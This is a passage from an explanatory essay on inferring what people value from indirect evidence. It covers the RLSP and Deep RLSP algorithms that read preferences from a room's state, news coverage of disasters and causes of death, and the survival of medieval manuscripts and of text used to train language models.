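4. Change the weights to make that room more likely, and repeat.

The third step uses the formula

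p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋T, a₋T, …, s₋₁, a₋₁, s₀ | θ)

where s₀ is the room as the robot found it, the other s terms are earlier states of the room, the a terms are Alice's actions, and the sum covers every possible past. To get the probability of one past, the algorithm multiplies the chance of its starting state by the chance of each action under θ and the chance that each action had the effect it did.

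Suppose Alice has crossed the room once. She could have walked straight ahead and broken the vase, or gone around it on the left or right, which takes two more steps. She gets 1 point for each step she spends at the door, so the direct path earns 2 points more. One candidate reward counts only these points, while the other also subtracts 5 if the vase breaks. When the outcome of each action is certain, the model makes each path's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its points.

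| Path | Vase | Points if she doesn't care | e to that power | Points if she cares | e to that power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Broken | 2 | 7.39 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Left | Intact | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Intact | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The chance of an intact vase is 2 out of 9.39, or 21%, if Alice doesn't care about it, and 2 out of 2.05, or 98%, if she does. Finding the vase intact therefore multiplies the odds that she cares by about 4.6. After two such trips, the factor would be about 21.

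RLSP adjusts the weights gradually instead of choosing between two candidates. Suppose it starts with a weight of zero on broken vases. The vase is never broken in the pasts that fit the room, but a person with the current weights would break it 79% of the time. The difference, 0 − 0.79, is negative, so RLSP lowers the weight on broken vases.

In this example, the weight would fall without limit, because a harsher penalty always makes an intact vase slightly more likely. Shah and colleagues prevent this by assuming from the start that weights are probably close to zero. The robot can therefore infer from the room that Alice dislikes broken vases, but the size of the inferred penalty depends partly on this assumption.

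### Vases, trains, apples and batteries

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small simulated rooms divided into squares. They chose a true reward for each room but gave the robot a stated reward that left something out. They compared RLSP with three other methods. One followed only the stated reward, and another added a penalty for any change to the room's features. The third, relative reachability, penalized the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

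| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Toy train | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Apples | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Batteries (easy) | Passed | Depended on settings | Depended on settings | Passed |
| Batteries (hard) | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
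| Distant vase | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

In the first room, RLSP inferred a penalty for broken vases and a slight preference for carpets, because most of Alice's possible paths crossed the carpets. The second room had a toy train that moved around a track and broke if the robot stepped on it. RLSP penalized broken trains but ignored the train's position, which changed regardless of what Alice did. The method that penalized change broke the train immediately to keep it in one place.

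The apple test had no stated reward. Alice had started with an empty basket, which now held two apples. RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in the basket, and the robot went on picking them.

In the battery tests, the train stopped unless someone gave it a new battery every ten steps. One of the two spare batteries was already gone, so RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and the robot used the remaining battery. RLSP also inferred that she disliked batteries, because someone who wanted to get rid of them would have left nearly the same evidence. In the hard version, where the stated reward mentioned only the purple door, the two methods that discourage change treated using up a battery as damage and let the train stop.

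Shah and colleagues built the last room to show how RLSP can fail. Alice's route went nowhere near the vase, but the robot's went over it. Alice would hardly ever have broken the vase even if she didn't care about it, so RLSP gave the vase almost no weight, and the robot broke it.

These results show that the idea can work, but not how often it would work in a real home. The researchers designed the rooms to illustrate particular strengths and weaknesses of RLSP, and gave it the relevant features and an exact model of each room.

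### When the room conflicts with the request

RLSP's inferred reward usually favors leaving the room as it is, so a robot that followed it alone would often do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore add the two rewards together:

final reward = inferred reward + λ × stated reward

The number λ sets how much the request counts. The robot ignores the vase if λ is too high and the request if it is too low. The researchers tuned λ in their tests, which they could do because they knew the true reward.

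The two rewards will often conflict, because people ask a robot for help when they want something to change. If Alice asks the robot to clean her messy room, the inferred reward won't favor tidying it. Shah and colleagues also tried using the stated reward as a first guess at Alice's preferences and letting RLSP adjust it, but this worked about as well and has the same problem.

The paper suggests separating the task Alice was doing, such as walking to a black door, from the things she wanted to keep unchanged, such as the vase. The robot could then ignore her old task and protect the vase while doing its own. It could also ask her when the two rewards conflict, though that would bring back some explicit feedback.

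### What the robot has to know

The method relies on the robot knowing how the room changes by itself. Dust settles on a vase whether or not anyone wants it to, so a robot that knows this would infer nothing about preferences from a dusty vase. A robot that doesn't might infer that Alice had worked to make the vase dusty. Shah and colleagues point out that nobody can learn how the world works from a single state of it.

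RLSP also requires a value for how long Alice has been acting. When the researchers set this value too low, RLSP could infer little, because one or two actions could serve many goals. When they set it too high, RLSP still correctly inferred what to avoid, because a vase that survives longer is stronger evidence of care, but it became worse at inferring tasks. For example, collecting only two apples in 100 steps would suggest that Alice didn't want apples much.

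Not knowing where Alice started did less harm. When RLSP treated every starting state as equally likely, it inferred weaker preferences about vases and apples, but the robot still behaved well. The robot even avoided the distant vase, because under this assumption Alice could have started at the purple door and had to walk around the vase to reach the black one.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that Alice could have changed the things she left alone. Suppose the vase is on a shelf she can't reach. All three of her paths across the room leave it intact, so the chance of finding it intact is 100% whether or not she cares about it, and the algorithm learns nothing. A taller robot would have no reason to be careful with the vase, even if Alice treasured it. If the robot's model wrongly assumes that she can reach the shelf, the robot would instead treat an intact vase as evidence that she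 cares about it, and a cracked one as evidence that she was content to leave it cracked.

Shah and colleagues give the atmosphere as a larger example. People need it to contain oxygen, but they didn't put the oxygen there, so RLSP wouldn't infer that they want it there. The researchers think this matters little for household robots but could matter for more capable systems.

### Replacing exact calculation with learned models

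RLSP's calculation covers every possible past, which is feasible only in tiny simulated rooms. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduced Deep RLSP, which samples likely pasts instead. One neural network predicts what action led to the current state, and another predicts the state before that action. By alternating between them, the algorithm works backwards from the observed state. It then simulates forwards from the start of each sampled past, using behavior that fits the current reward. Features that are more common in the backward simulations than in the forward ones gain weight and the others lose it, just as the weight on broken vases fell in the earlier example.

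Deep RLSP behaved like the original algorithm in the simulated rooms. Lindner and colleagues then tried it on simulated robots. For each task, they trained a program on the true reward and gave Deep RLSP only a single state from that program's behavior. The table shows the average true reward over three runs. "Resemblance" is a simpler method that rewards the robot for staying close to the observed state, without simulating the past. GAIL, an established imitation method, also received the action taken and the state that followed.

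| Task | Trained on true reward | Deep RLSP | Resemblance | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah runs forward | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah runs backward | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper (run ends if it falls) | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopper (penalty if it falls) | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

Deep RLSP learned something useful from one state in most tasks, but the simpler method scored higher in every task except the pendulum. This is probably because each state included the speed of the robot's joints, so a single state of a running cheetah nearly specifies the task. A picture of a room, by contrast, doesn't show how anything is moving. The scores also varied a lot between runs.

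Simulating the past was more useful when the observed state didn't directly show the goal. In the battery room, the resemblance method wrongly inferred that the robot shouldn't use up batteries. Lindner and colleagues also tested two skills that are hard to describe with a reward: balancing a cheetah on its front leg and making it jump. Deep RLSP learned a wobbly version of the balancing skill from one state, while the resemblance method did not produce balancing. The researchers judged this by watching videos, because their attempt to measure similarity was inconclusive.

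Good backward models were hard to train. Small errors added up, so simulating 30 steps into the past gave worse results than simulating 10. For the two skills, training a robot harder on the inferred reward also made its behavior worse, and the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips.

Lindner and Shah (2021) note in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, a summary of this work, that the "human" and the "robot" in these experiments were the same simulated machine. A household robot would have a different body from the people it learned from, and often several people would have shaped the room. They expect this to require new algorithms. Neither version was tested on a room that real people had lived in.

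### People, unfinished tasks and real arrangements

People seem to make similar inferences. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 people simple maps of a room with a pile of cookie crumbs on the floor, and asked where the person who dropped them had come from and where they were going (*Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*). A model that adds up possible paths, much as RLSP does, closely matched their average answers (correlation 0.94). This shows that people reason similarly to the model, but it doesn't show that either would be right about a real person.

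*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that, unlike RLSP, doesn't need to know how long the person has been acting or assume that they have finished. In one test, a fire alarm interrupted someone who was spelling a word with blocks, and the method had to infer the word from the blocks left behind. RLSP would treat the half-built word as the result the person wanted. The new method needed ten simulated paths per goal, compared with more than 300,000 for an earlier method, and its answers correlated strongly with those of 200 people. However, it has to check every possible goal in turn, which would be slow if there were many.

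Some later studies use arrangements made by real people. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 online workers arrange household objects in settings such as a pantry or a fridge. Models then predicted where each worker would put the remaining objects. A model that used only the objects already in place was right 37% of the time, or 31% in kinds of settings it hadn't trained on. A model that also used the worker's five other arrangements was right 59% of the time. Part of this gain probably comes from the second model's use of GPT-4, which has general knowledge about where things go. The workers didn't always put the same object in the same place, so no model could have been right every time.

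Even a perfect prediction wouldn't fully explain a person's choices. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four reasons for where people put things, including habitual convenience. A mug may be beside the sink only because that is where its owner puts it down, so a robot should be cautious about inferring a preference from its location.

Language models can also interpret a room using what they have learned elsewhere. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (2026) describes a vacuum robot that used GPT-4o to decide when to clean a living room. The model was generally able to recognize what people were doing and weigh cleanliness against respect for them. *TaskGround* (2026) addresses requests that a robot can understand only by considering the whole home, such as one from a grandmother who notices rain blowing into her office while she waits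 for a phone call. Unlike RLSP, these systems don't have to reconstruct how the room got into its current state. A language model may already associate vases with fragility, but it can't tell from that whether Alice cares about this particular vase.

### Leaving things in place and recording them

A room can reveal preferences that photographs and texts don't. People photograph burst pipes, but they also have them repaired, which shows that they didn't want the pipes to stay burst. Rooms also contain evidence of preferences too obvious to mention, such as an unbroken vase, even if nobody thinks it worth writing about.

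Taking a photograph requires someone to act, but leaving something in place doesn't. A box may sit in the hall for a year because its owner never got around to moving it. Lindner and colleagues make a similar point about Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. To learn from what people leave alone, a robot has to estimate how likely an object was to stay as it was if nobody cared about it. That estimate serves the same purpose as the baseline for photographs. The probability was 21% in the vase example, but it might be close to 100% for a box in an attic.

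People can also record things they cannot change. Someone can write about a distant war or photograph an eclipse, but neither event will affect how they arrange their living room.

Some objects in a room are also a kind of record. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) reviews evidence that people display things at home to show their identity, and leave small objects on seats to show that the seats are taken. The owners put these objects there partly for other people to see. A shelf of unread classics may therefore reveal more about how someone wants to appear to visitors than about what they like to read.

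## Which deaths the news reports

News organizations report only a few of the deaths that happen each day, while governments and aid agencies try to count them all. Researchers can therefore compare the news with a baseline, as they did with bird photographs. The differences they find are large, but whether they show how much anyone values different lives depends on how the researchers calculated them and why editors chose the stories.

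### Disasters on the evening news

In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied how American television covered 5,212 natural disasters in 143 foreign countries from 1968 to 2002. They searched an archive of evening news broadcasts on ABC, CBS, NBC and, from 1995, CNN. They counted a disaster as covered if a story's headline or summary named both the country and the kind of disaster, and the story aired between two days before the disaster and 40 days after it. The networks covered about one disaster in ten, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to about one in five.

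| Disaster | Number | In the news | Received US relief | Deaths needed to match one volcano death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 102 | 30% | 27% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 559 | 33% | 21% | 2 |
| Storm | 1,175 | 14% | 17% | 280 |
| Flood | 1,675 | 9% | 22% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 737 | 2% | 12% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 326 | 4% | 30% | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 114 | 6% | 1% | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 38 | 3% | 13% | 38,920 |

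The last column shows how many people must die in each kind of disaster, for every person who dies in a volcanic one, for both to have the same chance of coverage. The figures are adjusted for the number of people affected and for the country, year and month. By a similar calculation, 45 times as many people must die in an African disaster as in a European one for the same chance of coverage. These ratios are exchange rates, meaning the number of units of one good that are treated as equal to one unit of another. A later section covers exchange rates that researchers have calculated from the choices of language models.

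### How a tenfold difference becomes 38,920

The networks covered 30% of volcanic disasters and 3% of food shortages, which is only a tenfold difference. The exchange rate is much larger because it measures how many extra deaths would make up for that difference. Eisensee and Strömberg used a model of the form

chance of coverage = a + b × ln(deaths) + other factors

where a depends on the kind of disaster and b is the slope, which measures how much the death toll matters. They estimated a as 0.64 for volcanoes and 0.00 for food shortages, a gap of 64 percentage points between disasters that are otherwise alike. The slope was 0.0605. Setting the two chances of coverage equal and solving for the ratio of deaths gives

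ratio = exp(gap / b) = exp(0.64 / 0.0605) ≈ 39,000

The published figure of 38,920 differs slightly because of rounding.

With this slope, doubling the death toll raises the chance of coverage by about 4 percentage points, whether the toll goes from 10 to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. Closing a gap of 64 points therefore takes a little over 15 doublings, or more than 32,000 times as many deaths.

The next table keeps the gap at 64 points and changes only the slope.

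| Slope | Effect of doubling the deaths | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.030 (half the estimate) | 2 points | 1.5 billion |
| 0.0605 (the estimate) | 4 points | 39,000 |
| 0.121 (twice the estimate) | 8 points | 200 |
| 0.242 (four times the estimate) | 17 points | 14 |

The networks' preference for volcanoes is the same in every row, but the exchange rate changes with the slope. Because the slope is in the exponent, doubling it reduces the exchange rate to its square root. If a network ignored death tolls, the slope would be zero and no number of deaths could close the gap, even if the network only slightly preferred volcanoes. An enormous exchange rate can therefore result from coverage that hardly depends on the number of deaths, and need not show that anyone considers one victim worth thousands of others.

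Anything that makes the measured slope too shallow will also inflate the ratio. Death tolls are often rough estimates, and errors in them weaken the measured relationship with coverage. Networks also usually air their first story within days of a disaster, when editors may not know how many people have died.

The same calculation applies to the African figure. The networks covered 18% of European disasters and 4% of African ones. After adjustment for the kind of disaster, its severity and the date, the gap was 21 percentage points. The published ratio of 45 implies a slope of about 0.055, since exp(0.21 / 0.055) is about 45.

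The food shortage figure is especially uncertain because the data included only 38 food shortages, and 3% of 38 is about one disaster. The standard error of the food shortage estimate was 0.10, and changing the gap by that much multiplies or divides the exchange rate by about five. Two standard errors in either direction give a range from about 1,400 to 1.1 million, even if every other number is exact.

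The ratio also involves extrapolating far beyond the data. To match a volcano that killed 100 people, a food shortage would have to kill about 3.9 million, three times as many as the deadliest disaster in the sample.

Later research supports the general pattern more than the exact numbers. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events Such as Disasters*, matched 27,441 articles in English, Spanish and French to 470 disasters and terrorist attacks from the first half of 2020. Events got more coverage if they killed more people, or if they happened in countries that had larger economies or traded more with the news outlet's home country. The results suggest that GDP, rather than geography, explains the low coverage of African disasters. The researchers also tested the keyword method from the 2007 study and found significant errors.

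### The Olympics and competing news

In May 1999, a storm killed 278 people in India on the same day that a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no relief from the US government. A similar storm in India had made the news about a year earlier, when there were fewer competing stories. The American ambassador declared it a disaster two days later, and its victims received relief.

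Comparing two storms can't show that coverage led to relief, because the earlier one might have been worse in ways the death toll doesn't capture. A serious disaster attracts both coverage and relief, so the two would be correlated even if officials never watched television. Eisensee and Strömberg needed an instrument, something that affects whether a disaster makes the news but is otherwise unrelated to how much the disaster matters. A later section explains when instruments work.

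The study used two measures of how much other news competed with a disaster for airtime. The first was whether the Olympic Games were on, since the networks aired an average of 3.6 Olympic stories a day during the Games. The second was the number of minutes a typical broadcast spent on its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster, which is high when there is a lot of competing news. On the day of the verdict in O.J. Simpson's murder trial, the top three stories took up an average of 16.5 minutes of each half-hour program.

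A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. An extra 2.4 minutes spent on the top stories lowered the chance of coverage by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. Neither the Olympics nor the time spent on top stories was related to the number of people killed or affected, so the disasters that lost coverage weren't measurably less serious. A disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

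If the instruments affect relief only by changing coverage, dividing the fall in relief by the fall in coverage gives the effect of coverage on relief. In the estimate that uses both instruments and adjusts for severity, coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points, with a standard error of 25. This estimate applies to disasters that make the news only when there is little other news. For disasters in general, the average effect was unlikely to exceed 16 percentage points.

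One objection is that the Olympics and big news stories might also distract the officials who decide on relief. Using the Olympics alone gives an effect of 110 points, which is impossible for a probability. The data could be imprecise, or the Games could be distracting officials directly. Eisensee and Strömberg got similar results when they left out either the four most political summer Games or the periods with the most competing news. This makes it less likely that officials were distracted but doesn't rule it out.

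Someone inferring values from news broadcasts alone might conclude that Americans cared less about flood victims in August 1992 than in August 1993, but the real difference was that Barcelona was hosting the Olympics in 1992. However, competition from other news doesn't explain why volcanoes get more coverage than food shortages in an ordinary week.

Relief decisions, a second record of the same disasters, give a different ranking. The networks covered volcanic disasters about seven times as often as droughts, but droughts received relief slightly more often. One reason is that coverage depended mainly on how many people died, whereas relief depended about equally on deaths and on the number of people affected. The average drought affected 5.7 million people, compared with 39,000 for the average volcanic disaster. Neither record is a clean measure of American priorities, especially since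 coverage influenced relief.

### Murder, terrorism and heart disease

The news also covers ordinary causes of death out of proportion to how many people they kill. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with coverage of those causes in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of these deaths but 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together received more than half of the coverage.

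The analysis divides each cause's share of the coverage by its share of the deaths, as in the owl and crow example. In the *New York Times*, this ratio was 43 for homicide, over 18,000 for terrorism, and about one eighth for heart disease and cancer together. A homicide therefore got roughly 340 times as many articles as a death from one of these diseases. These ratios come from simple division, so a shallow slope doesn't inflate them as it does the exchange rates for disasters.

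The terrorism ratio is based on only 16 deaths in the United States that year, so 16 more deaths with the same coverage would have halved it. In notes on the method, Acisu (2025) says that the article counts include terrorism in foreign conflicts. They probably include coverage of Hamas's attack on Israel that October, but the death count leaves out its victims.

The three outlets gave each cause of death a very similar share of coverage, despite their different politics. Acisu found a similar pattern across more than 200 American outlets. Political differences between editors therefore can't explain much of the pattern, though the outlets could still share a habit that their readers don't.

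In *Death in the news*, Isch summarizes his 2025 study of major American news outlets from 1999 to 2020. The outlets published one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and one for every three homicides, but 36 articles for every death from terrorism. Coverage of a risk did rise when it killed more people, but as with disasters, the relationship was weak, and changes in the number of deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage.

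Past deaths may also be the wrong baseline, because people read the news partly to learn about new dangers. According to an earlier study described in *It Takes Two to Tango*, SARS and bioterrorism killed fewer than a dozen Americans in 2003 but generated over 100,000 media reports. A new infectious disease might kill far more people later, so editors could cover it heavily even if they gave every expected death the same weight. This explanation is less plausible for homicide, which kills a fairly predictable number of people each year.

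### What readers click and search for

The pattern could reflect what audiences value, what is new to them, or what editors can film. Headline experiments come closest to isolating the audience's role. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analyzed 12,448 experiments in which Upworthy, a website known for clickbait, randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story. Because the story was the same, differences in clicks could not be explained by how new the event was or how easy it was to film.

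In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word would raise it to about 1.42%. Words expressing sadness also increased clicks, but words expressing fear reduced them, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

Readers therefore do prefer negative words, but the effect is far too small to explain a 43-fold difference. The experiments varied only the wording, though, so they can't show whether readers would choose a story about a murder over one about heart disease. They also ran on a single site, between 2013 and 2015. Robertson and colleagues caution that clicking on a negative headline doesn't reveal how a reader feels.

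Searches show what people look for without an editor choosing for them. An earlier article also called *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Ritchie, 2019) reports figures that Nieman Lab (2019) traces to a project by Owen Shen, a student at the University of California, San Diego. Cancer caused just under a third of the American deaths he studied and received 37% of Google searches, but only 13 to 14% of coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. The coverage therefore greatly understated Americans' interest in cancer. But heart disease, which caused about a third of the deaths, received only 2 to 3% of both searches and coverage. Violent deaths also made up a larger share of searches than of deaths, so editors aren't inventing the public's interest in them.

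Searches have their own bias, since someone with a worrying lump has a practical reason to look up cancer. News coverage may also prompt searches. Even so, the difference between how much people search for cancer and how much the news covers it is evidence that the news is a poor guide to what its audience wants to know.

### Novelty and pictures

Our World in Data suggests novelty as one explanation for which deaths the news reports. Nearly 2,000 Americans die from heart disease every day, so a headline about it would be the same tomorrow as today, whereas each murder is a new story. Similarly, a family might photograph the first snow of the winter but not the tenth.

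Rarity alone doesn't explain which disasters make the news. Cold waves and food shortages are about as rare in the 2007 data as volcanic disasters, but the networks seldom covered them. Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to make the news if the networks had covered one of the same kind on another continent in the previous three days. If audiences tired of repetition, we would expect the opposite. *Understanding News Geography and Major Determinants of Global News Coverage of Disasters* (2014) similarly reports that unexpected kinds of disaster received less coverage around the world.

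Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, separated the effect of drama from that of rarity more directly. He had 250 people rate how dramatic they found 41 causes of death, then compared the ratings with media coverage in data from the United States, Germany and Switzerland. The media overrepresented the more dramatic causes even after he adjusted for how common each one was.

The novelty explanation fits better if it is narrowed to say that a news story needs something to have happened on a particular day. An earthquake has a date, but a food shortage develops over months. *The Newsworthiness of Brazilian Distress* (2026) reports that German articles about Brazil typically treat landslides as separate events but group wildfires together, and that most spikes in attention last only a day or two. A death from kidney disease also has a date, but it rarely changes anything for people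 who didn't know the person who died.

Slow disasters are also harder to film. Eisensee and Strömberg quote Andrew Natsios, who later headed the US government's aid agency. He wrote in 1995 that famines offer "fewer spectacular events to report on" than earthquakes or volcanoes. His remark supports both explanations, because a famine has no single dramatic day or picture.

Newspapers, like television, favored homicide and terrorism over disease, even though they can report a death without footage. A shortage of footage therefore can't be the main cause of that pattern, though it may still contribute to the gap between volcanoes and famines on television. Floods are also easy to film, yet the networks covered only 9% of them. How easily people can picture a death might also matter. Pachur's participants gave high drama ratings to fires, floods and drowning, and he suggests that being easy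 to visualize may be part of what makes a death dramatic.

None of these explanations accounts for the differences between countries. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) finds that German news favors landslides in some countries over those in others, so the kind of disaster can't be the reason. The links with GDP and trade that Cai and colleagues found could mean that audiences care more about people in countries they have ties to, that news organizations keep more reporters in rich countries, or that wealthy victims have better phones and internet connections. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need cases where reporters' access changed but the audience's ties to the country didn't, such as when a network closes a foreign bureau to save money.

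News coverage is therefore stronger evidence of a taste for drama than of the value people place on different lives. A reader who follows every murder trial probably wants fewer murders, and may care just as much about a parent's heart condition. Coverage doesn't reliably show what readers believe about the world either. Pachur found that people's estimates of how many people die of each cause didn't generally show the media's bias toward dramatic causes, and were more closely related to how people they knew had died.

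## What later people keep: manuscripts, library books and training text

News editors choose what to report within days of an event, but whether anyone can still read the report a century later depends on other people. A scribe copies a poem, a librarian buys a novel, and an engineer decides which web pages a language model will learn from. Like the curators of image collections, these people didn't make the records they keep. Their choices might still be good evidence of what people value, since keepers usually have more time to think than the people who made the records. To interpret those choices, we again need a baseline, in this case everything people could have kept, but much of that no longer exists.

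### Counting lost books

Before about 1450, Europeans copied books by hand, and a work disappeared when its last copy did. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many works disappeared this way. The researchers studied heroic and chivalric stories, such as those about King Arthur, in six languages. Nobody has a complete list of these stories, so they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Each work counts as a species, and each surviving manuscript as a sighting of it.

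The estimate depends on the rarest works. If nearly every known work survives in many manuscripts, few others are likely to have disappeared completely. If many works survive in only one manuscript, they came close to disappearing, and a lot of others probably did. The formula, called Chao1 after Anne Chao, one of the study's authors, is

original number of works = S + (1 − 1/n) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

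where

- S is the number of works that survive
- n is the number of manuscripts that survive
- f₁ is the number of works that survive in exactly one manuscript
- f₂ is the number that survive in exactly two

Suppose 20 works survive in 50 manuscripts, with 8 works in one manuscript each and 4 works in two each. The formula gives an estimate of 0.98 × 64 / 8, or about 8, lost works. The original total would then be about 28 works, of which 72% survive.

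The table shows the results for the real manuscripts.

| Language | Surviving works | In one manuscript | In two | Surviving manuscripts | Share of works surviving | Share of manuscripts surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69 | 42 | 8 | 176 | 39% | 5% |
| Dutch | 75 | 45 | 13 | 167 | 49% | 8% |
| French | 222 | 90 | 21 | 1,473 | 54% | 5% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 44 | 28 | 295 | 77% | 17% |
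| German | 128 | 36 | 19 | 1,088 | 79% | 15% |
| Irish | 188 | 69 | 54 | 449 | 81% | 19% |
| All six | 799 | 326 | 143 | 3,648 | 68% | 9% |

For the last column, the researchers calculated how many more manuscripts they would need to find before they could expect to have seen every missing work. They used this as an estimate of the number of lost manuscripts.

The true losses may be greater, because Chao1 gives a minimum for the original number of works. This minimum is close to the true number if the lost works were about as rare as those that survive in one manuscript. Historians who looked for the books listed in medieval library catalogs had estimated that about 7% of ordinary manuscripts survive, similar to the 9% here. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) applies the same kind of method to Gregorian chant.

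Kestemont and colleagues point out that Irish and Icelandic manuscripts were spread more evenly across works. French scribes made many copies of some stories and very few of others, so a fire or a careless owner could more easily destroy the last copy of a story. The differences in survival between languages therefore don't show that Irish readers treasured their stories twice as much as English readers did.

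### How much chance can explain

A work's survival is still some evidence of how often people copied it. Suppose each manuscript independently has a 9% chance of surviving. A work with 3 copies then has a 25% chance of leaving at least one, and a work with 30 copies has a 94% chance. Learning that a work survives therefore multiplies the odds that it had 30 copies rather than 3 by about 3.8. Ten surviving manuscripts would rule out 3 copies.

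But a work can have many copies by luck. Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, simulated French chivalric literature without giving any story an advantage. In every three-month step, each manuscript had the same chance of being copied and the same chance of being lost. After 250 simulated years, printing replaced copying by hand, so for the next 250 years manuscripts were lost but no new ones were made.

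The simulation best matched the real manuscripts when copying was about twice as likely as loss. At that ratio, one original in three disappears before anyone copies it, regardless of how good the story is. Camps and colleagues estimate that 40 to 50% of the French works and about 1% of the manuscripts survive, which is lower than the figures in the table. When they applied Chao1 to their simulated manuscripts, it overestimated the survival of works by a factor of two. The error may be smaller for real manuscripts, because the simulation didn't reproduce how real copies are distributed across works.

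Chance alone reproduced the typical number of surviving manuscripts per work and the typical time between the oldest and newest copies, but too few works with very large numbers of copies. Real copying also rose and fell with literary fashions and with disasters such as the Black Death. Camps and colleagues suggest that scribes may have favored some works, or that the pattern arose because authors often adapted existing stories into new ones. An unusually large number of surviving copies is therefore better evidence of medieval taste than survival in a single manuscript, though not proof.

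### One copy of every book

Manuscripts contain some information about demand, because people made more copies of the stories they wanted. Modern libraries discard most of this information by keeping a single copy of each book. This is a problem for research that uses Google Books, a collection of digitized books, to track how often people used each word in each year. The first version, from 2009, contained over 5 million books, mostly from university libraries.

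*Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) shows how misleading the word counts can be. Apart from reprints and new editions, each book counts once, however many people read it. An author who writes many books therefore has more influence on the counts than one who writes a single popular book. Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about a character called Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953. In the fiction part of the collection, "Lanny" was more common than "Hitler" for most of the Second World War.

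The kinds of books in the collection also changed. Pechenick and colleagues compared word frequencies in different decades and ranked words and symbols by their contribution to the difference. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, opening and closing parentheses contributed most, having become much more common. Capitalized "Figure", as in a reference to a diagram, overtook "figure" in the 1960s. These changes suggest that scientific writing made up a growing share of the collection. Even the first version of the fiction collection seems to have contained many medical texts, since "patients" was among the words whose use had grown most.

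This casts doubt on several claims about culture. One study found that mentions of any given year now decline faster than they used to, and concluded that society forgets its past more quickly. But scientific papers contain many dates because they cite other papers, and researchers in fast-growing fields tend to neglect older work. In the 2012 version of the fiction collection, which excludes most scientific writing, references to years don't show the rising peaks found in the full collection. The apparent change in cultural memory may therefore be a change in how scientists cite each other.

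Other studies had used the counts to measure individualism, urbanization and attitudes to gender, some with as few as two words or phrases. Pechenick and colleagues ask how much of any shift in gendered language comes from popular books and how much from new norms in scientific writing. The newer fiction collection is reassuring on this point, because "she" became more common there too, and by more than in the full collection. But *Is language evolution grinding to a halt?* (2015) examines English fiction and finds evidence against another claim, that language is changing more slowly.

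Some findings don't depend much on the scientific texts. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (2018) notes that 71% of the changes it identified in American English happened before 1900, and that later changes followed the same pattern. This answers the objection about science but not the one about popularity, because a word can become more common in what authors write without becoming more common in what people read.

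### Models trained on old text

Researchers have recently begun training language models on old writing, partly to study what people used to believe and value. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, wanted to learn how moral views change, so that AI systems don't lock in present views. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022. For each of nine centuries, they further trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model on that century's text. They then asked the models questions about morality and worldview.

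Models of distant centuries generally gave less similar answers about worldview than models of neighboring ones, but all nine centuries looked alike on basic moral principles. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some basic morality has been stable throughout history. However, every model started as Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, so the similarity could also mean that the extra training barely changed its answers about morality. When asked about God and the king, their 13th-century model answered, "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval subject. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models can reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

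Preparing the text may also have made it more modern. Qiu and colleagues had another language model correct scanning errors and translate old English into modern English. They also removed sentences with a high proportion of numbers and symbols, which make poor training data. Such a rule would delete much of a household's account book, although people's spending is good evidence of what they cared about.

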